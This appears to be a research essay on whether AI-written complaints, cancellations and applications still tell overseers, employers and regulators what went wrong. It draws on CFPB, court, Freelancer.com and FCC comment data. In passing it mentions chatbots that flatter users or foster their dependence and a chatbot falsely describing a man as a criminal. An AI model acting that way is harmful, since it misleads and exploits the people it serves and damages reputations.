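Researchers who study public services call the obstacles to using them "administrative burden". Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, follow earlier work in dividing these into three kinds. Learning costs include finding out which office to contact, compliance costs include filling in forms and collecting documents, and psychological costs include explaining the same problem to one official after another. They argue that AI agents could reduce all three. They also note that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain these burdens because they reduce demand. An authority may therefore receive few complaints because it chose to leave these burdens in place.

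A European who wants to complain about an AI system has to work out whether the AI Office or a national authority is responsible, and then describe the alleged infringement in detail. A language model could help with most of that, but it could do less for someone who expects the authority to ignore them.

On 22 October 2020, the FTC replaced its seven-step online complaint form with a two-step one and simplified the categories. Grosz and Raval found that completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of visitors did not change, so the increase came from people who came to the site to complain and would have given up on the old form.

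The complaints were 36% shorter, but more of them included the complainant's age and location and the company's name. The share that reported a financial loss stayed the same. Reports of telemarketing and impostor scams increased the most, and people often report these without having lost money, so the average problem may have become somewhat less serious.

The new form brought in more complaints from areas where victims had seldom complained. But complaints from Black and Latino consumers rose, if anything, slightly less than those from white and Asian consumers, so the racial gap remained. The FTC had also added messages about protecting the community, so the reduced effort may not explain the whole increase. If every agency achieved the same 28% increase, the share of fraud victims who complain would rise only from 5% to 6.4%.

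An invented example shows why easier complaining might close some gaps and leave others. Suppose a chatbot fault affects 1,000 fluent writers and 1,000 people who write in a second language. The longest each person would spend complaining is equally likely to be any time from 0 to 60 minutes. If a complaint takes fluent writers 9 minutes and the others 40, 850 fluent writers complain but only 333 of the others do. If a language model cuts those times to half a minute and 2 minutes, 992 and 967 complain, so the complainants reflect the mix of people affected almost perfectly.

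Suppose that half the second-language writers never complain because they expect nobody to listen. Complaints from fluent writers then go from 850 to 992, and complaints from second-language writers go from 167 to 483. The gap shrinks, but fluent writers still send about twice as many. To close the rest of it, the overseer would have to convince the silent writers that complaining is worth even two minutes of their time.

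City services are another comparison, because residents report faults such as broken street lights that affect other people too. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 33% increase in reports after Boston introduced an app for requesting services. But 67% of the app's users made only one report, and 91% made three or fewer, according to *The Urban Commons* (2019). If AI users behave similarly, few will build the record of accurate reports that would help an overseer decide whom to believe.

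Boston residents also reported mainly problems near where they lived. *O'Brien Lecture II* found that, in a database of 131,010 callers to the city's service line, 82% never reported anything more than about two blocks from home. Northeastern University's *Custodianship in the Urban Commons* attributes this to territoriality, the tendency to treat nearby places as one's own. AI users may likewise report what spoils their own work and overlook what harms strangers, however easy reporting becomes. A city can use duplicate reports of the same fault to estimate some of what goes unreported, but only where at least a few people report.

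### Is leaving a better signal?

Unlike complaints, cancellations are expensive to fake. To fake 10,000 cancellations of a $20-a-month subscription, someone would first have to spend $200,000. Cancelling also takes no writing skill. But the company learns little from a cancellation about what went wrong, and outsiders may not know it happened.

Claude Code's troubles in spring 2026 illustrate both problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes three changes that made the tool worse. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that made the model discard its earlier reasoning, and tightly limited the length of some responses on 16 April. Users complained for weeks, and several said they had cancelled. Anthropic at first attributed the problems to deliberate changes it had already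 announced. It published a full explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

Outsiders could not count the departures because Anthropic did not publish subscriber numbers, and the figures they could see showed growth. The company's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion, and Similarweb, which tracks web traffic, reported that growth in Claude app users had accelerated in March. Thousands of people can leave a product growing that fast without visibly affecting the total.

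Anthropic could count its cancellations but would still have had to work out their causes. During the same period, it had outages, put limits on peak-hour usage and tested a change to what its $20 plan included, while OpenAI offered a popular alternative. The count would not have distinguished users who left because of the limits from those who left because of the bug. A complaint that the tool had become forgetful would have been a much better clue to the bug. Boycotts make cancellations even harder to interpret, since someone who cancels over a company's politics may have no objection to how its model behaves.

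The case also fits Hirschman's concern about who leaves first. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws. Experienced programmers could notice the decline and judge whether a rival was better. If enough of them had left, the remaining users would have been least able to tell Anthropic what was wrong.

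Some dissatisfied users neither leave nor complain. *Extending the Hirschman Model* adds avoidance, grudge-holding and retaliation to the possible responses. A user who gets a dangerous answer about medicines might stop asking the chatbot about health but keep paying for help with email. The developer might notice fewer health questions but would receive no cancellation or complaint.

Other users want to leave but can't easily. An employee may have to use the assistant their employer chose, and a business may have built its software around one company's model. Their continued use is weak evidence that they are satisfied. Some users also like what harms them, such as a chatbot that flatters them or encourages them to depend on it. They may cancel when the developer fixes the problem, as may users attached to a particular model, so cancellations can rise after a safety improvement.

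People who never chose to use an AI system cannot leave it in protest. This applies to a man whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal, or a job applicant whom an AI screening tool rejects. In the model from Gans and colleagues, a company that earns nothing from someone has no reason to offer them a concession, so these people need a regulator, a court or publicity. They also have the most to learn before they can complain, since they may not know which system was involved, or even that AI was involved. A language model could help them find the right authority and write to it. But they seldom have a record of the conversation or decision that harmed them, so their complaints are among the hardest for an overseer to check.

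## How much has AI increased complaining?

Complaints are rising at public bodies in several countries, and many officials blame AI. It is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused, because other factors were also pushing complaints up over the same years. Nearly all the evidence comes from courts, ombudsmen and financial regulators, and very little from channels that deal with AI systems.

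### Surges that officials blame on AI

Schmitz and colleagues searched for "flooding", which they define as an AI-enabled rise in the number or complexity of requests that strains a government service. They had a language model list 2,288 services in 12 countries and search the web for evidence on nearly all of them, and a person reviewed the results. To qualify, a case needed a specific way in which AI could make submissions easier, a statement or action showing a corresponding change in demand, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

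Researchers found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and in the other 26 only outside sources, such as news outlets, did. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In 87%, a language model wrote legally sophisticated text, and in almost every case people still handled the rest of the process. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI, and some letters in these cases ran to more than 4,000 pages.

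Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of these rises. Only 25 of the cases have yearly counts, and some of the rises began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But they argue that any other explanation would require many officials and reporters to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and the search included only cases in which somebody had blamed AI. The 84 cases also can't show how common flooding is, since a service whose officials never mentioned AI in public was unlikely to be included.

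The share of longer and more complex submissions may be high partly because officials notice them more easily. A 40-page letter full of legal phrases looks machine-written, while a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. If agents began sending one-click flags to an AI developer, the developer would have no text to make it suspicious.

### What the counts show

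Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) have grown enormously, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

Complaints almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the only cause. Growth then slowed before speeding up sharply after 2023. That acceleration is consistent with a growing contribution from AI, but also with anything else that changed at the time. The counts also overstate how many people complained, because someone with a problem on their credit report can complain about up to four companies in one submission. The CFPB has also noticed people filing more complaints per session and coming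 back more often.

The change in trend is clearer in the US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. Their share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release, and grew by 3 points a year after it. The number of cases they filed rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while the number filed by lawyers fell slightly.

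There was no clear jump at the release, which is what one would expect if people adopted the tool gradually. But the increase was uneven. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 7.4 percentage points in civil rights cases, barely changed in intellectual property cases, and fell in immigration and Social Security cases. Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the overall rise.

*Generative complaints* collected three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies, including the Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints about social housing in England. The figures are erratic but rise overall. None of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role, and the article calls the evidence for it "circumstantial and anecdotal". Such figures can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the Pensions Ombudsman's online form was unavailable for a period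 in 2023, and complaints surged when it returned.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. A spokesperson said that AI-generated complaints sometimes rely on legal arguments that don't apply in Australia. This is good evidence that people are using AI to complain, but it isn't good evidence that they wouldn't have complained without it.

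### How much of the text did AI write?

Researchers have estimated the AI-written share of CFPB complaints in two ways. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated it for the whole collection without classifying individual complaints. Broadly, their method relies on differences in how often people and language models use particular words. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 5% of sentences written by AI. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in this month's complaints, AI probably wrote about a quarter of this month's sentences. Using many words at once makes the estimate much steadier.

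The method estimated the AI share at 1.5% before ChatGPT, 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024. The 1.5% must be almost entirely error. In tests on mixtures with a known AI share, the estimates were about 2 points too high, so the last figure should perhaps be nearer 16%. But the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited and text from models that imitate human writing well, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound. Growth may have been slow after August 2023 because fewer new people were taking up AI, or because its writing had become harder to recognise.

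Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, instead ran a commercial detector on each of 1.13 million complaints. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more. A lower threshold would have caught more AI text, but it also flagged more complaints from before ChatGPT. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met the 99% threshold. This is lower than Liang and colleagues' estimate, partly because of the threshold and partly because their estimate counts sentences rather than whole complaints. A second detector agreed with the first 94% of the time, although two detectors can make the same mistakes.

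At this scale, AI-written text can't account for most of the growth. Complaints to the CFPB rose by about 1.53 million between 2023 and 2024. If AI wrote 17.7% of the complaints throughout 2024, it wrote about 564,000. Even if it had written none the year before, and none of the people who used it would have complained otherwise, those complaints would explain only 37% of the rise.

AI can also prompt a complaint without writing it. *Generative complaints* found that popular chatbots explain where to complain and offer a draft, and a user may take the advice but write the complaint themselves. Many people who let AI write their complaints would also have complained anyway. The share of complaints written by AI could therefore be higher or lower than the share that AI added. Both studies also end in 2024, before the CFPB's complaints doubled again.

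Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, estimated from a small sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments (*response to the FCA review into the long-term impact of AI*, 2026). Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, describes these replies as apparently "generated or heavily assisted by AI". They come from people whose complaints the service was already handling, so the figure doesn't measure how many new complaints AI brought in. But it suggests that AI can add work to each complaint even if the number of complaints stays the same.

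### What else could have raised the numbers?

Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the CFPB's complaints in 2025. The agency attributes much of the growth to credit-repair companies, which people pay to remove bad entries from their credit reports, and to social media personalities who give credit advice. It mentions language models and AI agents as a further complication.

Complaints about credit reports rose from about 150,000 in 2019 (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*) to 5.8 million in 2025. All other complaints rose from roughly 200,000 to 830,000. A chatbot can draft a complaint about a bank fee as easily as one about a credit report, so AI alone does not explain why credit report complaints grew nearly 40-fold and the rest about fourfold. Companies and online advisers that encourage people to dispute their credit reports explain the difference better.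 They also account for some of the fourfold rise, because many complaints about debt collection and credit cards involved entries on credit reports.

The two causes may work together. If a credit-repair company uses AI to write one template and sends it on behalf of 5,000 clients, a detector will flag 5,000 complaints as AI-written. But the template made them easy to send, and it would have done so even if a person had written it.

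Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Complaints about current and savings accounts jumped in early 2025 after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases. Companies may also be treating customers worse, and ruling that out requires an independent measure of harm, such as Raval's customer lists.

### Are the added complaints weaker?

If a body's standards have not changed, the share of complaints it upholds can show whether the added ones are weaker. Suppose an ombudsman used to receive 1,000 complaints a year and uphold 40% of them, and now receives 2,000. If it still upholds 40%, the added complaints are as sound as the old ones. If it upholds 20%, that is 400 complaints, the same number as before, so none of the added ones were sound. If it upholds 30%, that is 600, so a fifth of the added complaints were sound. An overseer who saw only the fall from 40% to 30% might conclude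 that the added complaints were mostly worthless, even though they had exposed 200 more wrongs.

The British and Australian counts cover complaints received, so they do not allow this calculation. The CFPB does not rule on complaints, but companies tell it whether they gave the consumer relief, such as money or a corrected record. In 2025 they gave relief in about 37% of the 6 million complaints it sent them, or roughly 2.2 million. The CFPB received fewer than 1.7 million complaints in all of 2023, so at least half a million of the complaints added since then must have led to relief. Those complaints were not necessarily all valid, since a company may find it easier to delete a disputed entry than to defend it.

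Companies also returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One national credit bureau returned more than 90% of them. Its customers are unlikely to be so much more dishonest than its rivals' customers, so the figure probably reflects how that bureau sorts complaints more than how many are false.

Shin and colleagues found that 49.3% of AI-written complaints to the CFPB obtained relief, compared with 39.9% of those probably written by a person. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also compared areas where AI use was more or less likely, based on how many homes had internet access and how many residents spoke another language at home. From this comparison, they estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if internet access and language affect relief solely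 through AI use. Neither had a detectable link with relief before ChatGPT was released, which supports this assumption, but something else could have changed in those areas afterwards.

Higher relief is still weak evidence that a grievance is better. In the same researchers' experiments, people acting as complaint handlers were more willing to pay compensation after ChatGPT had edited a complaint without changing its facts. The analysis also suggests that people who used AI would have had less success without it. Shin and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps the disadvantaged, but it could also mean that some of these people had weaker cases. Their data also can't show whether AI attracted people who would not otherwise have complained.

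Cohen-Sasson flagged federal complaints as likely AI-written if they had even sentence lengths, a wide vocabulary and many words typical of AI. Among complaints that plaintiffs had written without a court template, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, but their plaintiffs won no more often. These figures cover only finished cases, and dismissals tend to come early, so the gap may change as slower cases end. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also met the test for flagging, so the flagged group includes some that people wrote without AI.

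The results may be opposite because complaint handlers and judges look for different things. A company's complaint handler can concede a small claim once the problem is clear, and AI is good at explaining problems clearly. A judge has to decide whether the facts support a legal claim, and a chatbot cannot supply facts the plaintiff doesn't have. It may also encourage people to sue over grievances the law does not cover.

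### Spam, or demand that was held back?

Some of the added material only creates more work. The Financial Ombudsman Service describes submissions that are incoherent, far too long or full of invented laws and past decisions, all of which its caseworkers have to check. Some consumers who rely heavily on AI also become less willing to compromise and ask for a final decision when they might have settled. Paid representatives, who can take up to 30% of any award, have sent about 200 pages of error-filled argument in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. The underlying grievance may be real, but the volume of text makes it harder to find.

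Many people with legitimate complaints don't make them, and AI could help them do so. Grosz and Raval cite an estimate that suggests only 5% of fraud victims complain. If so, complaints could double without any being false, and 90% of victims would still not have complained. In the federal courts, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70% of the others, so a few habitual litigants did not file most of them. AI use in CFPB complaints began mainly in areas where more people speak another language at home. By late 2024 it was also slightly higher in areas with less education (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). The Financial Ombudsman Service also finds AI useful to people who struggle to express themselves in writing.

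However, the poorest people do not seem to have gained most. Among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36% after ChatGPT's release. AI can write a complaint for someone who cannot afford a lawyer, but that person still needs the time and confidence to pursue it.

The court figures suggest that many new people are filing, with real grievances and somewhat weaker cases, while the CFPB's figures are more consistent with companies and repeat complainants having found an easy way to dispute credit reports. AI probably contributed to both, but no one can yet reliably estimate its share of either.

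Feedback on AI systems differs from most of these complaints in what the sender can gain. Schmitz and colleagues expect flooding mainly where success brings money and applying used to be hard enough to keep people away. Rating a chatbot's reply thumbs-down brings no money and was always easy, so help with writing should add few ratings. Refund claims against AI companies fit the description much better. Complaints to the EU's AI Office fall in between, because they take work to write but bring the sender no money.

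## Does a machine-written message tell the reader less?

The best evidence comes from hiring. Job platforms can record which applications workers wrote with AI and later learn how well those workers did the job, so researchers can measure how much an application revealed about its writer before and after AI could write it. Complaint channels rarely keep such records.

### What a tailored application was worth

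*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications.

To measure how closely a proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model grade about 1.6 million of them on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read its details and understood its goal, and four were about general quality, such as correct English and a professional tone. Each answer scored 0, 1 or 2, and the five answers about the job counted double. A proposal nearly identical to one the worker had sent elsewhere scored zero on those five. The researchers then scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small test, the model's grades were at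 least as close to a person's as two people's grades were to each other.

Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers valued the tailoring, and general quality alone had no detectable effect on whom they hired. Yet workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This fits Spence's theory of signalling and suggests that even a minute or two of effort can be informative.

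In April 2023 the site introduced a button that wrote a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the scale, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By spring 2024, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in the score at only about $15. They may still have been overvaluing it, because a higher score no longer predicted a five-star result among the workers they hired.

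The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted success about as well as before. Galdin and Silbert estimate that doubling it was associated with a success rate about 3.5 percentage points higher before ChatGPT and 3.2 points higher afterwards. But employers can't see how long a worker spent, and they could no longer infer it from the text, because among proposals made with the AI writing button, those that took longer were slightly less tailored.

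Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals from the model to estimate who would lose if employers could learn nothing from them. Without proposals, employers in the model hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers competed mainly on price, and able workers tended to need higher pay. Reputation was a poor substitute for proposals, because reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for hiring weaker workers.

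### Employers stop believing the letter

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same button using 5.8 million bids for programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how much a letter's distinctive words overlapped with the job post's. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the button, so they could compare workers with and without access. Using the button increased tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Access helped workers less if they had already tailored their letters well, so the differences between letters narrowed.

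After the button appeared, the link between tailoring and getting a callback (on this site, a private conversation with the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before reduced the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and those who had not reduced it by just over a quarter.

Employers could not see who had used the button, and they gave less weight to everyone's letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers in the second group may have used other AI tools, but those who still wrote their own letters probably got less credit for tailoring them too.

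The comparison between workers with and without access is good evidence that the button made letters more tailored. The evidence that the button caused employers to discount those letters is weaker, because it comes from comparing all employers before and after the button appeared. Any difference could also reflect GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only five weeks earlier. Still, the change came within the first month and lasted, and Galdin and Silbert found a similar change using a different measure of tailoring.

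Employers relied more on workers' past records instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks strengthened by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. These results are less negative than those of Galdin and Silbert's model, partly because the model removed all the information in proposals, while real employers lost only some of it. Job completion is also a crude measure, since a weaker worker may finish the job but do it worse.

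Recruiters may ignore much of what AI improves. In *Labor market signals*, Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments with cover letters and found that language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants. But the applicants got no more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standardised sections that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly, though this preference is useful only if they can tell which letters those are.

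### When AI makes a message more informative

AI does not have to make messages less informative. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that the effect depends on whom it helps. In their model, somebody sends a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business plan, to a reader who wants to know how much expertise the sender has. The quality of the pitch is

*s* = *a* + *e* + *b* + *ε*

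where *a* is the sender's effort, *e* is their expertise, *b* is how much AI improves this particular sender's pitch, and *ε* is luck. The reader sees only *s*. Everyone in the model ends up making the same effort, so the reader can allow for it, but cannot separate the other three.

Suppose an expert would write a pitch of quality 7 without AI, and a novice one of quality 4. If AI adds 1 to the expert's pitch and 3 to the novice's, they become 8 and 7, and a little luck could easily reverse their order. If AI adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they become 10 and 5, so the reader can tell them apart more easily than before.

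If AI helps experts only slightly more than novices, readers can still learn less from the quality of a pitch than they did before, because AI also helps some people more than others with the same expertise. In one case that Cowgill and colleagues plot, expertise and luck each have a variance of 1, and the help from AI has a variance of 2. Without AI, the quality of a pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise. If the help from AI is unrelated to expertise, that share falls to a quarter. It rises above half only if the correlation between expertise and help from AI exceeds about 0.44, and a correlation of 0.7 would raise it to about two-thirds. Readers could also learn more if AI helped novices so much that the best pitches reliably came from them, but Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely in practice.

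They tested the model in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Each writer had experience in only one of two fields. Job seekers had worked in either data science or management consulting, and entrepreneurs in either retail or education. Each wrote one pitch for the field they knew and one for the field they did not, then revised both with ChatGPT. The evaluators, who had hired or invested in the relevant field, each read eight pitches and estimated the probability that the writer had experience in it. The researchers told them which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

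ChatGPT improved the pitches and made them more alike. Cowgill and colleagues report that it also increased evaluators' errors by 4–9%, but the increase depends on the measure. The simplest measure, average squared error, rose by only about 1%, and chance could explain that. Even without ChatGPT, evaluators had an average squared error of about 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. They seemed to notice that ChatGPT had made the pitches less useful, since they said they would pay about $39 instead of $37 for further evidence, such as a background check.

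The average combines two groups of writers with opposite results. ChatGPT helped novices more among writers from English-speaking countries (the covariance between expertise and help was −0.034), but it helped experts more among writers from other countries, such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea (+0.056). Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an expert with limited English can still steer the model with the field's vocabulary, which a novice with limited English lacks.

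By one measure of error, evaluators became about 19% less accurate about the first group and about 16% more accurate about the second. The second group's result is the best evidence so far that AI can make a message more informative, but it is not strong. Another measure, based on the evaluators' uncertainty, showed no clear improvement for that group. ChatGPT also improved the second group's pitches less than the first group's, although the model predicts the reverse. The result may not hold for newer AI models, which can supply more of the expertise novices lack.

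### Better wording for the same facts

Shin and colleagues found a higher rate of relief for AI-written complaints, which could have come from what people said or only from how they said it. To isolate the wording, they took 20 real complaints to the CFPB and had ChatGPT edit each one to make it clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing its facts. About 300 people rated complaints from 1 to 7 on how likely they would be to offer compensation, and the edited versions scored 0.31 points higher. The advantage was 0.32 in another group, all of whom had work experience in finance. It was 0.17 with a new set in which edited and unedited complaints were equally long.

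In an earlier test, the same researchers had people rate 108 complaints written before ChatGPT, half of which had won money from the company. The successful complaints scored 0.53 higher than the others. Editing the wording changed ratings by between a third and three-fifths of that gap.

The experiments don't show whether the readers made worse decisions, because nobody determined which complaints deserved compensation. Someone with a valid claim may have written it so badly that a company would reject it, and editing would then help the company decide correctly. But editing a weak claim would make a wrong decision more likely. The raters also judged hypothetical cases and had no money at stake.

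Complaint handlers may also come to discount good writing, as employers did. Shin and colleagues could not check this, because the public data do not identify who handled each complaint. If handlers do, people who use AI will lose some of their advantage, and people who write well without AI probably will too.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote half of them and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators' reply rates to the two kinds of email differed by only about two percentage points, and that on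 three of the six issues they did not differ.

The researchers had students write half of the letters in the experiment, so those letters were no better evidence of what voters wanted than the AI-written half. Legislators replied to both, which is often taken to show that AI can pass for a constituent. The replies also suggest that legislators had no good way of recognising an insincere letter even when a person wrote it. AI made such letters easier to produce. A reply is also a weak measure of influence, since an office can send a standard response without changing anyone's mind.

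Few legislators in 2020 would have suspected that software had written to them. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) examines what happens once people know that software could have written the messages they receive. The hiring studies suggest that readers will then trust all letters less, including sincere ones.

### From judging people to checking events

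An employer reads a cover letter mainly to judge the writer, but an overseer reads a complaint to learn what happened, so the complainant's writing skill is irrelevant. When a developer can check the event in the stored conversation, machine-written complaints don't lose information the way cover letters on Freelancer.com did.

Employers have no equally quick check. In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job as a trial. The article also mentions live interviews and tests.

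The hiring results are more relevant to how an overseer decides which complaints to check. A developer that receives 10,000 complaints and has time to investigate 200 is much like an employer with 60 applications for one job. If it chooses the longest or most carefully written complaints, it relies on the kind of signal that stopped working on Freelancer.com. It would probably take longer than employers to notice the problem, unless it also checked some of the other complaints.

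The model from Cowgill and colleagues helps identify which parts of a complaint will remain informative. For complaints, the equivalent of the model's expert is someone who really experienced the fault. AI can write fluent, plausible detail for anyone, but if it asks for the chatbot's exact reply, it helps people who have that reply much more than people who don't.

Suppose that half of real complaints and a fifth of fabricated ones are fluent and detailed. Fluent detail then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If AI raises both shares to 95%, the ratio falls to 1, and the overseer can no longer use fluent detail to distinguish real complaints from fabricated ones. Now suppose that 40% of real complaints quote a harmful reply that the developer can find in its records, but only 2% of fabricated ones do, because few fabricators bother to get the chatbot to produce one. The ratio is 20. If an AI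 assistant prompts users for the quotation and raises the share among real complaints to 80%, the ratio doubles to 40. But if fabricators also use AI agents to elicit harmful replies, and the share among fabricated complaints rises to 20%, the ratio falls to 4.

The finding that employers also discounted letters written without the button is a serious warning for regulators and journalists, who often have little more than the text to go on. They may be less likely to believe a person who carefully describes a real harm in their own words, because other people can produce similar descriptions without effort.

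The reassuring finding that hiring continued much as before is less likely to apply to complaints about AI systems. Employers on Freelancer.com could also rely on a record of each worker's past jobs and reviews, but most people who complain about an AI system have no such record. Employers in Galdin and Silbert's model chose workers less well but also paid them less, while an overseer that investigates the wrong complaints gets no offsetting benefit.

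The experiments on wording apply most directly to customer support, where staff may settle a small refund claim from the text alone. Good writing probably influences AI companies' support staff as it did Shin and colleagues' participants. Staff can easily check a claim about a lost subscription payment against billing records, but a claim that a coding agent wasted a day's work is much harder to check, so the customer who describes it best may get the refund.

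## What happened when petitions, reviews and takedown notices could be mass-produced?

Government agencies, shopping sites and search engines had to cope with mass-produced messages from form-letter campaigns, paid reviewers and simple scripts long before ChatGPT, so there is a fairly long record of how they responded. They often relied on these messages looking alike, but language models have made that much less reliable.

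### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and let the public comment on them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

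| Who produced the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for a broadband industry campaign | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| One 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unidentified | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment, and was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The marketing firms were supposed to get each person's consent before commenting in their name. One advertising company claimed that 1.5 million people had agreed, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign*. It had actually copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct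 knowledge of the fraud.

Most of those names belonged to real people, so looking them up would not have exposed the fraud. The timing and wording were more suspicious. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, 2022) reports that on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments entered the record in the same second. About a third came from temporary or disposable email domains, and only about 6% of all the comments were unique.

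The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 800,000 comments that differed in meaning from the form letters and fraudulent campaigns. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) reports that 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. That percentage comes from a manual review of 1,000 comments, all but three of which opposed it (Education Week, 2018). If the 1,000 were a random sample, the true share was almost certainly above 99%. The fake comments were split almost evenly between the two sides, so they would have made a lopsided response look closely divided.

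People who write their own comments care more than most, so the 99.7% does not measure American public opinion. The filter also discarded every form letter that someone had sincerely signed. It caught the fraudulent campaigns of 2017 only because they reused their text. With a language model, the same firms could have worded all 8.5 million comments differently, and many would have passed as unique.

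The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. Singel criticises the agency for doing nothing to prevent fraudulent comments or to help anyone understand the genuine ones.

### What agencies do with a form letter

An agency can disregard the number of comments more easily than their content. The law on rulemaking requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, and courts have required them to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. An agency may therefore have to reply to a single letter with a new argument, but extra copies of an old letter give it nothing new to answer.

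The best evidence of what this means in practice comes from a study that Prasad describes in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*. It covered comments on 21 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed between 2012 and 2016. The researchers compared 720 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters, with 417 comments from companies and organisations. The average campaign letter had 223 words, while one consumer group's comment ran to 16 pages of data and recommendations.

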